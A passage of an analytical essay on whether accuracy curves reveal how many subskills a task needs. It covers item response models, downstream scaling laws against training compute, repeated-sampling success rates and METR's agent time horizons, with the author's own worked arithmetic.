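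Bolt and colleagues found that the exponent ξ rose with the number of judgements within every item, but this doesn't settle the question either. The power model holds an item's $a$ and $b$ fixed across all its versions, so only ξ can change to fit the extra difficulty. It would have to rise even if the true curves were symmetric.

They also rejected strict proportionality between ξ and the number of judgements, by 72 points. They suggest that correct and wrong options may differ in appeal, or that examinees may expect a certain number of correct options. The penalty matters here too, because DIC penalises the flexible version, with 303 exponents, almost the same as the proportional one, with 83 constants. In the first table, proportionality is a decent approximation, since the exponent is between 0.45 and 0.56 per judgement in nine of the ten rows. The exception is the row where examinees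 judge only the correct option.

### Can the exponent be read as a count?

An average exponent of 0.62 for a single judgement can't be a number of steps. Bolt and colleagues interpret exponents below 1 as a sign of several routes to success, but two equal routes would give $1-(1-s)^2$, which is a different curve. Guessing could also explain the low exponent. Lee and Jo cite earlier findings that a guessing parameter can account for asymmetry and vice versa, and they warn that a parameter doesn't always describe what its name suggests.

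The level of ξ is also hard to estimate. Near the top of the curve, doubling ξ has almost the same effect as raising the difficulty $b$ by $0.69/a$ (own arithmetic). *Identifiability analysis of the fixed-effects one-parameter logistic positive exponent model* (2025) proves that the parameters of one version of Samejima's model are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data couldn't determine their values. That version treats each examinee's ability as a separate unknown, whereas Bolt and colleagues assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, so the proof doesn't directly cover their analysis. Their randomised design also makes the ratios between exponents more reliable than the levels. If one judgement has success rate $s$ at some ability, then $\ln P$ is $\xi \ln s$, so the ratio of two such logarithms at that ability equals the ratio of the exponents, whatever $s$ is.

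Lopsided curves can arise without any steps. *Approximating multidimensionality with asymmetric unidimensional IRT models* shows that they appear when a test draws on several abilities, its harder and easier items draw on different ones, and the analyst places everything on a single scale. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers complexity from an ordinary test. It matters less for Bolt and colleagues, who compared versions of the same item, though accepting right options and rejecting wrong ones might still require different abilities.

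Some items may even have the opposite asymmetry. In *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models*, Wallin and Huang (2026) chose the curve $1-\exp(-e^x)$, the mirror image of the Gumbel curve, as plausible for multiple-choice mathematics questions that people can solve in several ways. When Wang and colleagues analysed science answers from PISA 2015, an international school assessment, their model fitted markedly better when the curve's shape could differ between items than when all items shared one standard shape. A researcher who assumed that every item was a chain of necessary steps would misinterpret the results of such a test.

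### From ability back to compute

The analogy between ability and compute is weakest in how the two are measured. The ability scale is estimated from the same answers that the curves describe, and stretching or squeezing it changes the shape of every curve. Bolt and colleagues show how this can hide asymmetry. When they fitted symmetric curves, the estimates for the most able examinees moved closer to the average, which allowed the symmetric curves to fit. With the power model, those estimates spread out again. Training compute is a count of operations, so nobody can rescale it to make a curve fit.

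The test also stops at five judgements, which is too few to show whether steepness levels off. That depends on how success on a single judgement changes with ability near 100%, and few examinees were able enough to show this. If ability follows a bell curve, only about 15 of the 648 were more than two standard deviations above the average (own arithmetic).

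## What accuracy measured against training compute can reveal

Training compute gives researchers a fixed scale for language models, and they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. But most published curves show average accuracy over a whole benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, so they reveal little about how many subskills each question needs.

### A law that fits twelve benchmarks

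Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. On twelve benchmarks, they fitted the law

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They chose this form because accuracy on some benchmarks speeds up at low compute and slows down later, which an ordinary power law for accuracy can't reproduce.

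They fitted the law to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean absolute error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with six constants. Each form did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simpler law's lead is small. That law's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

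OpenAI's GPT-4 report used the same form in 2023. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute.

Solving the law for accuracy gives

$$Q = \exp\left(-A e^{-\alpha \ln C}\right)$$

which is the Gumbel curve again. As with answer length in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, requiring $k$ such subskills would multiply $A$ by $k$ and leave $\alpha$ alone. It is tempting to reason backwards from this, and to treat a good fit with a large $A$ as a sign of many subskills.

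The size of $A$ alone isn't enough to estimate $k$, partly because it depends on the unit of compute. With compute in single operations, $A$ is about 120 million for GSM8K and about 1,100 for WebQS, a set of factual questions. With compute in units of $10^{21}$ operations, $A$ is 1.8 for GSM8K and 2.1 for WebQS, so the order reverses (own arithmetic). Estimating $k$ would also require the value of $A$ for a single subskill with the same $\alpha$, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

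The curve also depends on the training data. The main training mixture contained 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When Krajewski and colleagues instead trained models on C4, a collection of web text, accuracy on the code and mathematics benchmarks stayed at chance level, even though the problems required the same number of steps.

A benchmark could follow the law even if none of its questions required combining subskills. If each question had a compute threshold above which every model answered it correctly, and those thresholds followed a Gumbel distribution, average accuracy would trace the same curve. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim a mechanism, and they leave open whether a mixture of easy and hard questions, or some process by which errors decay, could explain the law.

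### Exponents and widths

The fitted constants appear in an appendix, but its column labels don't match the formula. With the labels as printed, the formula gives almost exactly 100% accuracy on every benchmark for any realistic amount of compute. If the first column is $e^{-\alpha}$ and the second is $\ln A$, the formula gives 55% for GSM8K at $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, close to the roughly 58% implied by the reported errors. The exponents below use that reading (own arithmetic).

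| Benchmark | Kind of question | Exponent α | 10–90 width, in orders of magnitude of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 0.29 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.21 | 6.5 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.18 | 7.6 |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 0.13 | 10.4 |

Accuracy rises slowly even on GSM8K, where going from 10% to 90% takes a roughly 4,000-fold increase in compute. The runs used for the predictions cover only about four orders of magnitude of compute, so most of the widths of these rises are extrapolations.

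The exponents don't correspond to the apparent number of steps either. GSM8K and programming problems both take several steps, but GSM8K has the steepest curve and programming has one of the flattest. The maximum slope for GSM8K is 2.9 times that for WebQS. If both tasks consisted of logistic subskills with the same rate, and difficulty didn't vary between questions, the ratio could be at most 1.47, so something other than the number of steps must account for much of the difference.

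The width doesn't determine $k$ even for a single task. A hundred logistic subskills give a 10–90 width only 3% narrower than ten do, and a small difference in the subskills' unknown rate would hide that gap. GSM8K's width would fit one logistic subskill with a rate of 0.53, ten with a rate of 0.39 or a hundred with a rate of 0.37 (own arithmetic).

### The two ends of the curve

The ends of the curve contain more information. With equal logistic subskills, the slope of $\ln P$ against $\ln C$ approaches $k\alpha$ at very low success, while the slope of $-\ln(1-P)$ approaches $\alpha$ near 100%. Dividing the first slope by the second gives $k$, and the unknown rate cancels:

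$$\frac{\text{slope of } \ln P \text{ at the bottom}}{\text{slope of } -\ln(1-P) \text{ at the top}} = \frac{k\alpha}{\alpha} = k$$

At a measured success rate $P$, the ratio is $k(1-P^{1/k})$, which is smaller than $k$ and approaches it only as $P$ nears zero. Success rates that low are difficult to measure. The table gives the ratio at three success rates, with the top slope measured close to 100% success (own arithmetic).

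| Lowest success rate measured | 1 logistic subskill | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Gumbel subskills, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.001% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 |

A researcher who knows $P$ can solve the formula for $k$ without measuring the very bottom of the success curve. But at 1% success, the two slopes would have to be accurate to well within 20% to distinguish ten subskills from a hundred. At one success in 100,000 attempts, the researcher can count a few subskills fairly accurately and distinguish ten from a hundred.

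A plot of accuracy against training compute looks the same whether a task requires a hundred subskills with logistic success curves or one subskill whose curve already has the Gumbel shape. Inferring the number of subskills from the plot therefore requires separate evidence that a single subskill's curve is logistic.

When subskills differ in difficulty, the count comes out too low. For the earlier task with nine easy subskills and one that is six logits harder, the ratio is 1.8 at 1% success and 5.2 at one in 100,000 (own arithmetic), although the task has ten subskills. The easy subskills affect the ratio only where they too begin to fail.

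Errors in the test can distort the estimate of $k$ more. Lucky guesses keep the success rate above some floor, which flattens the bottom slope and makes $k$ look too small. Wrong or ambiguous answer keys keep the failure rate from reaching zero, which flattens the top slope and makes $k$ look too large. When Krajewski and colleagues added a maximum accuracy to their law, they got 90% for PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), 91% for HellaSwag and 95% for LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), but also 51% for WebQS, which they consider unlikely to be right. A ceiling estimated from models that score far below it isn't reliable enough for estimating $k$.

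Their main fit also excludes runs scoring less than five percentage points above chance, because such low scores are noisy. Excluding them is reasonable for forecasting, but it removes the low end of the curve, which contains most of the information about $k$.

### Success rates that ordinary tests record as zero

Repeated sampling can recover some of that lower end. In *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (2023), the first version of *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues started with small open models that seemed unable to do two BIG-bench tasks. Pythia-410M (410 million parameters) solved none of 41 Emoji Movie questions, which involve naming a film from a string of emoji, with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per question it solved two at least once, and with 10,000 it solved 31. On 50 questions about dates, it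 solved 0, 8 and 42 with the same numbers of attempts.

Their measure, PassUntil, turns this into a success rate. The model keeps answering a question until it has succeeded $r$ times, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2, and the researchers record the number of attempts $K$. The estimated success rate is $r$ divided by the average of $K$. They stop at a limit, such as 100,000 attempts, so a question the model never solves by then still has no measurable success rate.

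The order of operations matters because, with $r = 1$, a researcher who calculated $1/K$ for each series of attempts and then averaged the results would report a true success rate of 1% as nearly 5% (own arithmetic). This bias would be largest at the bottom of the curve, where it would flatten the slope that the ratio test depends on.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and one on code and other text. They predicted the largest model's success rate from the smaller models, either by fitting one curve to the whole benchmark or by fitting a curve to each question and averaging the predictions. When a question was too hard for the models to succeed often enough, they estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the correct answer. The percentage errors in the table are calculated from their figures.

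| Task and training data | Measured success | Error, one curve for all questions | Error, separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the paper's abstract was partly luck, given the other three errors. The forecasts also extend only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, which is about 2.6 times as much compute when training text grows with model size. The measurements are more useful than the forecasts here, because PassUntil could track improvement even when the success rate was 0.26%. At that rate, a test of 41 questions with one attempt each would record no successes about 90% of the time (own arithmetic).

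### A disputed test of the multi-step explanation

Hu and colleagues also used their measurements to argue against the multi-step explanation of emergence. They plotted $\ln(-\ln P)$ against the logarithm of model size, where the Gumbel curve is a downward-sloping straight line. They call an ability emergent if the line bends and falls faster as models grow. Four tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples showed this bend.

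Their proof about steps with different exponents gives a bend in the opposite direction, and they conclude that multi-step reasoning can't cause emergence. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits (mechanisms inside the network) that can each solve the task, and that the fastest-improving circuit eventually takes over. A curve with two circuits fitted their data better, but it has four constants instead of two, and they describe their validation as superficial.

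The refutation depends on each step following the Gumbel curve. If each step is logistic, the line for even one step bends in the emergent direction, and its steepness, in units of $\alpha$, rises from 0.21 at 1% success to 0.95 at 90%. For ten equal logistic steps, the steepness rises only from 0.80 to 0.99, because multiplying the success rates of $k$ equal steps moves the line up by $\ln k$ and leaves a straighter part of it in the measurable range (own arithmetic).

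A single logistic skill therefore counts as more emergent by this definition than a task made of ten such skills. Strong bending in the visible range is some evidence that a task doesn't consist of many equal logistic steps. It isn't evidence that the task has only one step, nor is a straight line evidence that it has several.

### How averages hide the number of steps

Even perfect measurements wouldn't help much if researchers pooled them over questions of very different difficulty, because pooling flattens the curve just as averaging over ability does. If all the questions are equally difficult, going from one logistic subskill per question to very many reduces the curve's standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at most. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the curve's standard deviation falls only from 2.70 to 2.38 logits, or 12%. If the difficulties have a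 standard deviation of 4 logits, it falls from 4.39 to 4.20, or 4% (own arithmetic). A modest difference between two benchmarks in the scatter of difficulty could easily outweigh the effect of going from one subskill to a hundred.

Real scatter may be much larger than two logits. Hu and colleagues report that a model with 0.5 billion parameters solved an easy HumanEval problem 36% of the time and a hard one 0.06% of the time, a gap of 6.8 logits. They chose the two problems to illustrate a contrast, so typical gaps are smaller, but a benchmark that contains both will have a broad curve.

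The easy problem also shows how much steeper the curve for one question can be than the curve for a whole benchmark. Success rose from 0.4% with 30 million parameters to 80% with 1.5 billion, as compute increased roughly 2,500-fold, or about three and a half orders of magnitude. Under the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to HumanEval as a whole, the same rise would take almost eight orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). The models and training data differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

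Repeated attempts give independent evidence that success rates vary across problems. If every problem had the same success rate, the share still unsolved would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. At 20% success per attempt, 11% of problems would remain after ten attempts, 1.2% after twenty and 0.01% after forty (own arithmetic). Krajewski and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training compute, the negative logarithm of the HumanEval pass rate falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce such a decline, which is much slower than exponential.

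Scatter also changes what the fitted constants mean. Suppose each question follows the Gumbel curve with exponent $\alpha_q$, but the average over questions has a smaller exponent $\alpha$. Requiring $k$ subskills delays each question, and therefore the average, by $\ln k / \alpha_q$. This multiplies $A$ in the benchmark's fitted law by $k^{\alpha/\alpha_q}$ instead of $k$. If $\alpha_q$ is twice $\alpha$, requiring ten subskills multiplies $A$ by about 3.2 (own arithmetic).

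Forecasting the delay for one task from the benchmark's exponent gives too large a number. At GSM8K's exponent of 0.37, ten subskills would appear to need about 480 times as much compute as one, but only about 22 times as much with the exponent doubled to 0.75 (own arithmetic).

Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates, as OpenAI did, avoids this distortion if all problems share one exponent and differ only in $A$. The average of $-\ln P$ then follows the law exactly, with the average of the $A$ values in place of $A$. But a single problem with no recorded success makes the average infinite, so the method needs either repeated sampling or the removal of the hardest problems.

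### Curves that a product of improving skills can't explain

The product rule restricts the direction of a composite task's accuracy curve as well as its steepness. If every subskill improves with compute, the product of their success rates has to rise too, but many measured curves don't rise.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), performance closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. The other 28 fell into five groups: tasks where larger models did worse, tasks where the trend changed direction, tasks with a very noisy trend, tasks with no trend, and tasks where performance rose suddenly in an S-shape.

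The 39% figure comes from plots against loss, not compute, and the classification behind it counts an S-shaped breakthrough as irregular, although a composite task should produce that shape. Only the tasks where performance fell or changed direction conflict with treating success as a product of steadily improving subskills, and noise could explain some of those.

Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models on the same tasks and found that accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set and rose steadily in the other. The experiments differed in model design, prompts and the number of answer options. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A researcher who inferred the number of steps from one set of curves could get a different answer from the other.

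Opposing trends within a benchmark can also create a sudden rise in its average score. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, which they sorted into ten levels of difficulty. As compute grew, scores on the hardest questions first fell and later rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-bench tasks, including arithmetic.

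One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, below the chance level of 25%. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". Slightly better models can do worse on such a question because they have learned the physics but not yet how to handle the negation. A product of success rates can describe this only if one of the rates falls for a while as compute increases.

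Part of the pattern may come from the sorting. Wu and Lo used the smaller models' scores to define difficulty, then plotted the trends of those same models. Very small models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, so they score about the same on every question. If somewhat larger models concentrated their probability on fewer options without getting better at picking the right one, their scores would rise on some questions and fall on others by chance. Sorting by those scores would put the questions that rose in the easy group and the ones that fell in the hard group. This would produce opposing early trends, although it wouldn't explain why the easy questions later get worse. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would show whether the sorting contributes to the pattern.

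*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that training runs split into successes and failures across random seeds. This split can make the curve for a single series of models look even steeper. Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful ones 95%, and a fourfold increase in compute raises the share of successful runs from 30% to 70%. The average score then rises by 36 percentage points. But a researcher who trains one model at each scale has a 49% chance of seeing a 90-point rise and a 9% chance of seeing a 90-point fall (own arithmetic).

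The $4/e$ limit helps distinguish such cases from composition. If a composite's success curve is more than 1.47 times as steep as that of its steepest logistic subskill, the product rule with independent subskills can't be the whole explanation. Other possible causes are differences between seeds, opposing trends within the test, a change in training data, or a subskill whose last failures disappear faster than they would on a logistic curve. The comparison requires the maximum slope of each subskill, measured on the same models and averaged over several seeds, so a composite curve alone is not enough.

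### The experiment that would settle it

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both the number of required steps and the amount of training compute while holding everything else fixed. The Korean reasoning benchmark described at the start comes closest, since it measured the accuracy of 19 models at every step. Research on AI agents has plenty of data on task length, but mostly from existing models.

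The experiment could be small. Researchers could build tasks that chain 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of equal difficulty, and test a series of small models on them, all trained on the same mixture of data, with several seeds at each scale. They could measure low success rates by sampling repeatedly. They would also need to check that the models perform each step as well inside a chain as they do alone.

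The results would depend heavily on the shape of the curve for one step. The table gives the predicted change in the 10–90 width as the number of steps increases from 1 to 16 (own arithmetic).

| Curve for one step | Change in 10–90 width |
|---|---|
| Gumbel | None |
| Logistic | 28% narrower |
| Normal cumulative | 46% narrower |
| Failure exponential in compute | 70% narrower |

Most of the logistic curve's narrowing would occur early, with a 16% reduction in width from one step to two. If the single-step curve were logistic with α = 1, tasks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps would need 2.4, 5.3, 11 and 23 times as much compute as a single step to reach 50% success. For a Gumbel curve with the same exponent, the factors would be 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the delay would distinguish the two shapes less clearly than the width.

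## Success of AI agents on tasks with more steps

The product rule also makes predictions about a single model whose training compute is fixed, while the number of steps in the task varies. If each step fails independently at a rate $q$, the model completes a task of $k$ steps with probability $(1-q)^k$. The number of steps it completes half the time is

$$k_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.69}{q}$$

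A model that fails 1% of steps completes 69-step tasks half the time, and halving its failure rate doubles that length.

With power-law error, $q$ falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$, so $k_{50}$ grows in proportion to $C^{\alpha}$. This is the delay formula for logistic subskills, solved for the number of subskills instead of the compute. Doubling $k_{50}$ takes twice as much compute at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

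Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a short test, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

### A test that needs only two task lengths

Real tasks seldom have a known number of steps. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of this time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%.

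These two horizons are enough to test the simplest version of the product rule. If human time is proportional to the number of steps, and every step fails at the same constant rate, then

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.32$$

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, whatever the failure rate. Toby Ord (2025) derived this ratio in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and compared it with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were.

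Newer models have much lower ratios. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for that model on the original set of tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger set, come from a March note on modelling choices by METR (2026), which states the 50% horizon and implies the 80% one. I calculated the ratios below from these figures.

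| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The long horizons are the least certain figures here. METR's larger set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the confidence interval for a horizon often spans a factor of two in each direction. In its announcement of that set, METR (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, so it relied on estimates for the rest. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

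The test also assumes that the time a human needs for a task is a proxy for its number of steps. METR describes a horizon as a measure of task difficulty, and in a January note on limitations, METR (2026) stresses that it isn't the length of time an AI can work independently. METR also excludes the tasks that would fit the product rule best. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because several people could split them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, so they may contain harder steps as well as more steps.

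### Many steps or one hardest step

Ord applies the product rule to time instead of steps. In his account, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a human, regardless of what has happened so far. Its 50% horizon therefore works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The steps don't have to be equal, as long as any two stretches of work that would take a human the same time are equally risky.

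Jacob Hilton proposed an alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is also more likely to include an especially hard one, and he approximates the difficulty of the whole by the difficulty of that one. In his model, the task draws $n_T$ random numbers and the AI draws $n_M$ from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if the highest number of all is one of its own, which happens with probability

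$$P = \frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to human time, the success rate is a logistic function of log task length with a slope of exactly 1. The AI succeeds half the time when $n_T = n_M$ and 80% of the time when $n_T$ is a quarter of $n_M$, so the predicted ratio of the task length at 80% success to the length at 50% success is 0.25.

Hilton checked the slope against METR's original data. The slopes for 14 language models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, which corresponds to ratios between 0.14 and 0.29 (own arithmetic). Most were a little below 1, as he expected, because errors in the recorded human times flatten the curve.

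Suppose an agent fails each subtask of a given task at a constant rate, as Ord assumes, but the rate differs from task to task. If the rates follow an exponential distribution, the average success curve is exactly Hilton's (own arithmetic). A ratio of 0.25 therefore can't show whether a single hard subtask decides the outcome, because many equal risks would produce the same ratio if the rates varied in this way.

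Ord replied that it would be more natural to model the AI as facing the subtasks one at a time, each with its own success rate, and to multiply those rates. He called his own model a first approximation and expected a better one to outperform it eventually. Hilton acknowledged that both models have gaps. Ord's constant failure rate leaves out recovery from small errors, and Hilton's model leaves out failures on the easier subtasks.

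The choice between accounts matters most to people who need high reliability. Given a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes under Ord's constant rate and about 7 minutes under Hilton's model. Under METR's fitted curve, it would be about 19 seconds (own arithmetic). METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

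### Why the measured curves are so shallow

METR attributes part of the curve's shallowness to failures on very easy tasks. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks would predict almost certain success on the shortest ones. Agents occasionally fail those too, and each such failure fits a steep curve very poorly, so the best overall fit is shallower.

METR showed this by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to more than 0.22 (own arithmetic), close to Hilton's prediction. Most of the gap between this model and the two simple accounts therefore comes from tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

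Such failures needn't contradict the product rule, because some causes of failure, such as misreading the instructions or submitting the answer in the wrong format, don't depend on the task's length. If 10% of attempts fail for such reasons and the steps otherwise fail at a constant rate, the ratio drops from 0.32 to 0.20, or to 0.11 if 15% do (own arithmetic).

Errors in the human task times flatten the curves further. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of its best estimate of the true time, while 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. Errors as large as those in the guesses would lower Ord's ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.32 to about 0.24, even if agents failed in the same way (own arithmetic). When METR tried to correct for these errors, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon became 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80%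 horizon became 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. METR warned against relying much on these values because the correction extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise.

Tasks of the same length also differ in how hard they are for an AI. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This range includes GPT-5's 50% horizon. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all of six runs on only 1.6% of them (own arithmetic).

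Averaging over such different tasks flattens the curve, just as averaging over questions of different difficulty does. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and the logarithms of these rates follow a bell curve. The ratio would fall from 0.32 to 0.25 if a task one standard deviation above the middle had a failure rate about 2.7 times that of a typical task of the same length, and to 0.09 if the factor were about 12 (own arithmetic). A factor of 12 is large, but GPT-5's results show that large differences exist, and these would add to the effects of noisy times and failures on easy tasks.

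The figure of 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 may be too low. METR's fitting procedure at the time included a term that made every curve slightly shallower, which METR removed in March 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's public data with a different procedure, keeping only tasks that an agent had attempted at least twice. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, this gives a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a ratio of 0.25. On the larger set, the ratio is 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the latter is in line with METR's (own arithmetic from the fitted slopes).

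### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

A shallow curve could also mean that agents fail less often as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $\exp(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa})$, where $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven language models and worse for seven others.

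These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He put most of them at a κ of about 0.6, which would give a ratio of 0.15 (own arithmetic). He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar κ to other agents, because its widely separated horizons had led him to expect a lower one.

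But tasks that differ in risk produce the same pattern. An agent with a constant failure rate on each task soon fails the risky ones, so its successes at longer lengths come increasingly from the safer ones. The average failure rate then falls with length even though it stays constant within each task. Ord pointed this out in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a ratio of 0.25 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The ratios for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 meet that condition, so neither is evidence that agents become more reliable as they proceed. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 0.254 before rounding, slightly above the limit, which would suggest a failure rate that rises during a task. But the difference is too small to mean much when the horizons are so uncertain (own arithmetic).

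Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether an agent's failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at an equally risky two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. This also holds on average across tasks that differ in risk, if the mix of risky and safe tasks is the same at every length. The task length at which an agent succeeds in both of two attempts half the time should then be exactly half its 50% horizon. If the failure rate falls instead, that length should be less than half the horizon.

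Zhao found that it was usually more than half. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the larger set, the estimate is 78% of the 50% horizon (calculated here from the fitted shift). On the original tasks, the results for all five leading agents were inconsistent with a constant or falling failure rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at separate times. On the larger set, the same was true of three of the five agents with enough data for this comparison. However, the results were unclear for all ten leading agents when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing.

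If the finding holds, it could be either because agents become less reliable as they proceed or because a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. METR's data can't separate these explanations because each task has only one length.

### A simulated network attack with 32 steps

In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent has to carry out a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The test's designers counted its steps, so human time isn't needed as a measure of task length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test as a chain of 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, with a score for each milestone reached. The researchers used five runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

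With so few runs, the share completed is only a rough guide to reliability per step. If all steps are equally difficult and independent, three complete runs in ten would imply that each step fails 3.7% of the time, and six in ten would imply 1.6%. The length of task that a model would complete half the time would then rise from 18 steps to 43. But if two equally capable models each attempted the task ten times and completed nine runs between them, a given model would have six or more of the nine about 18% of the time by chance (own arithmetic).

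A few hard steps could produce the same results. If 31 of the steps always succeeded, the success rate on the remaining one would only have to rise from 30% to 60%. The effective number of subskills would then be close to 1, and adding easy steps to the attack would barely change the outcome. If all the steps were equally hard, adding the same number of steps would lower success a lot.

The average number of steps completed per run helps distinguish these cases. If all steps are equally difficult, a model that completes 30% of its runs should average 18 steps, and one that completes 60% should average 25. A higher average with the same share of complete runs would suggest that the difficult steps come late. With equally difficult steps, a model that averages 16 steps should complete about 22% of its runs. If it completed none, that would be only weak evidence for a late obstacle, since the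 chance of this happening with equally difficult steps is 29% in five runs and 8% in ten (own arithmetic). Counting how many runs stop at each milestone would be much more informative, because a single hard step would stop most of them at the same place.

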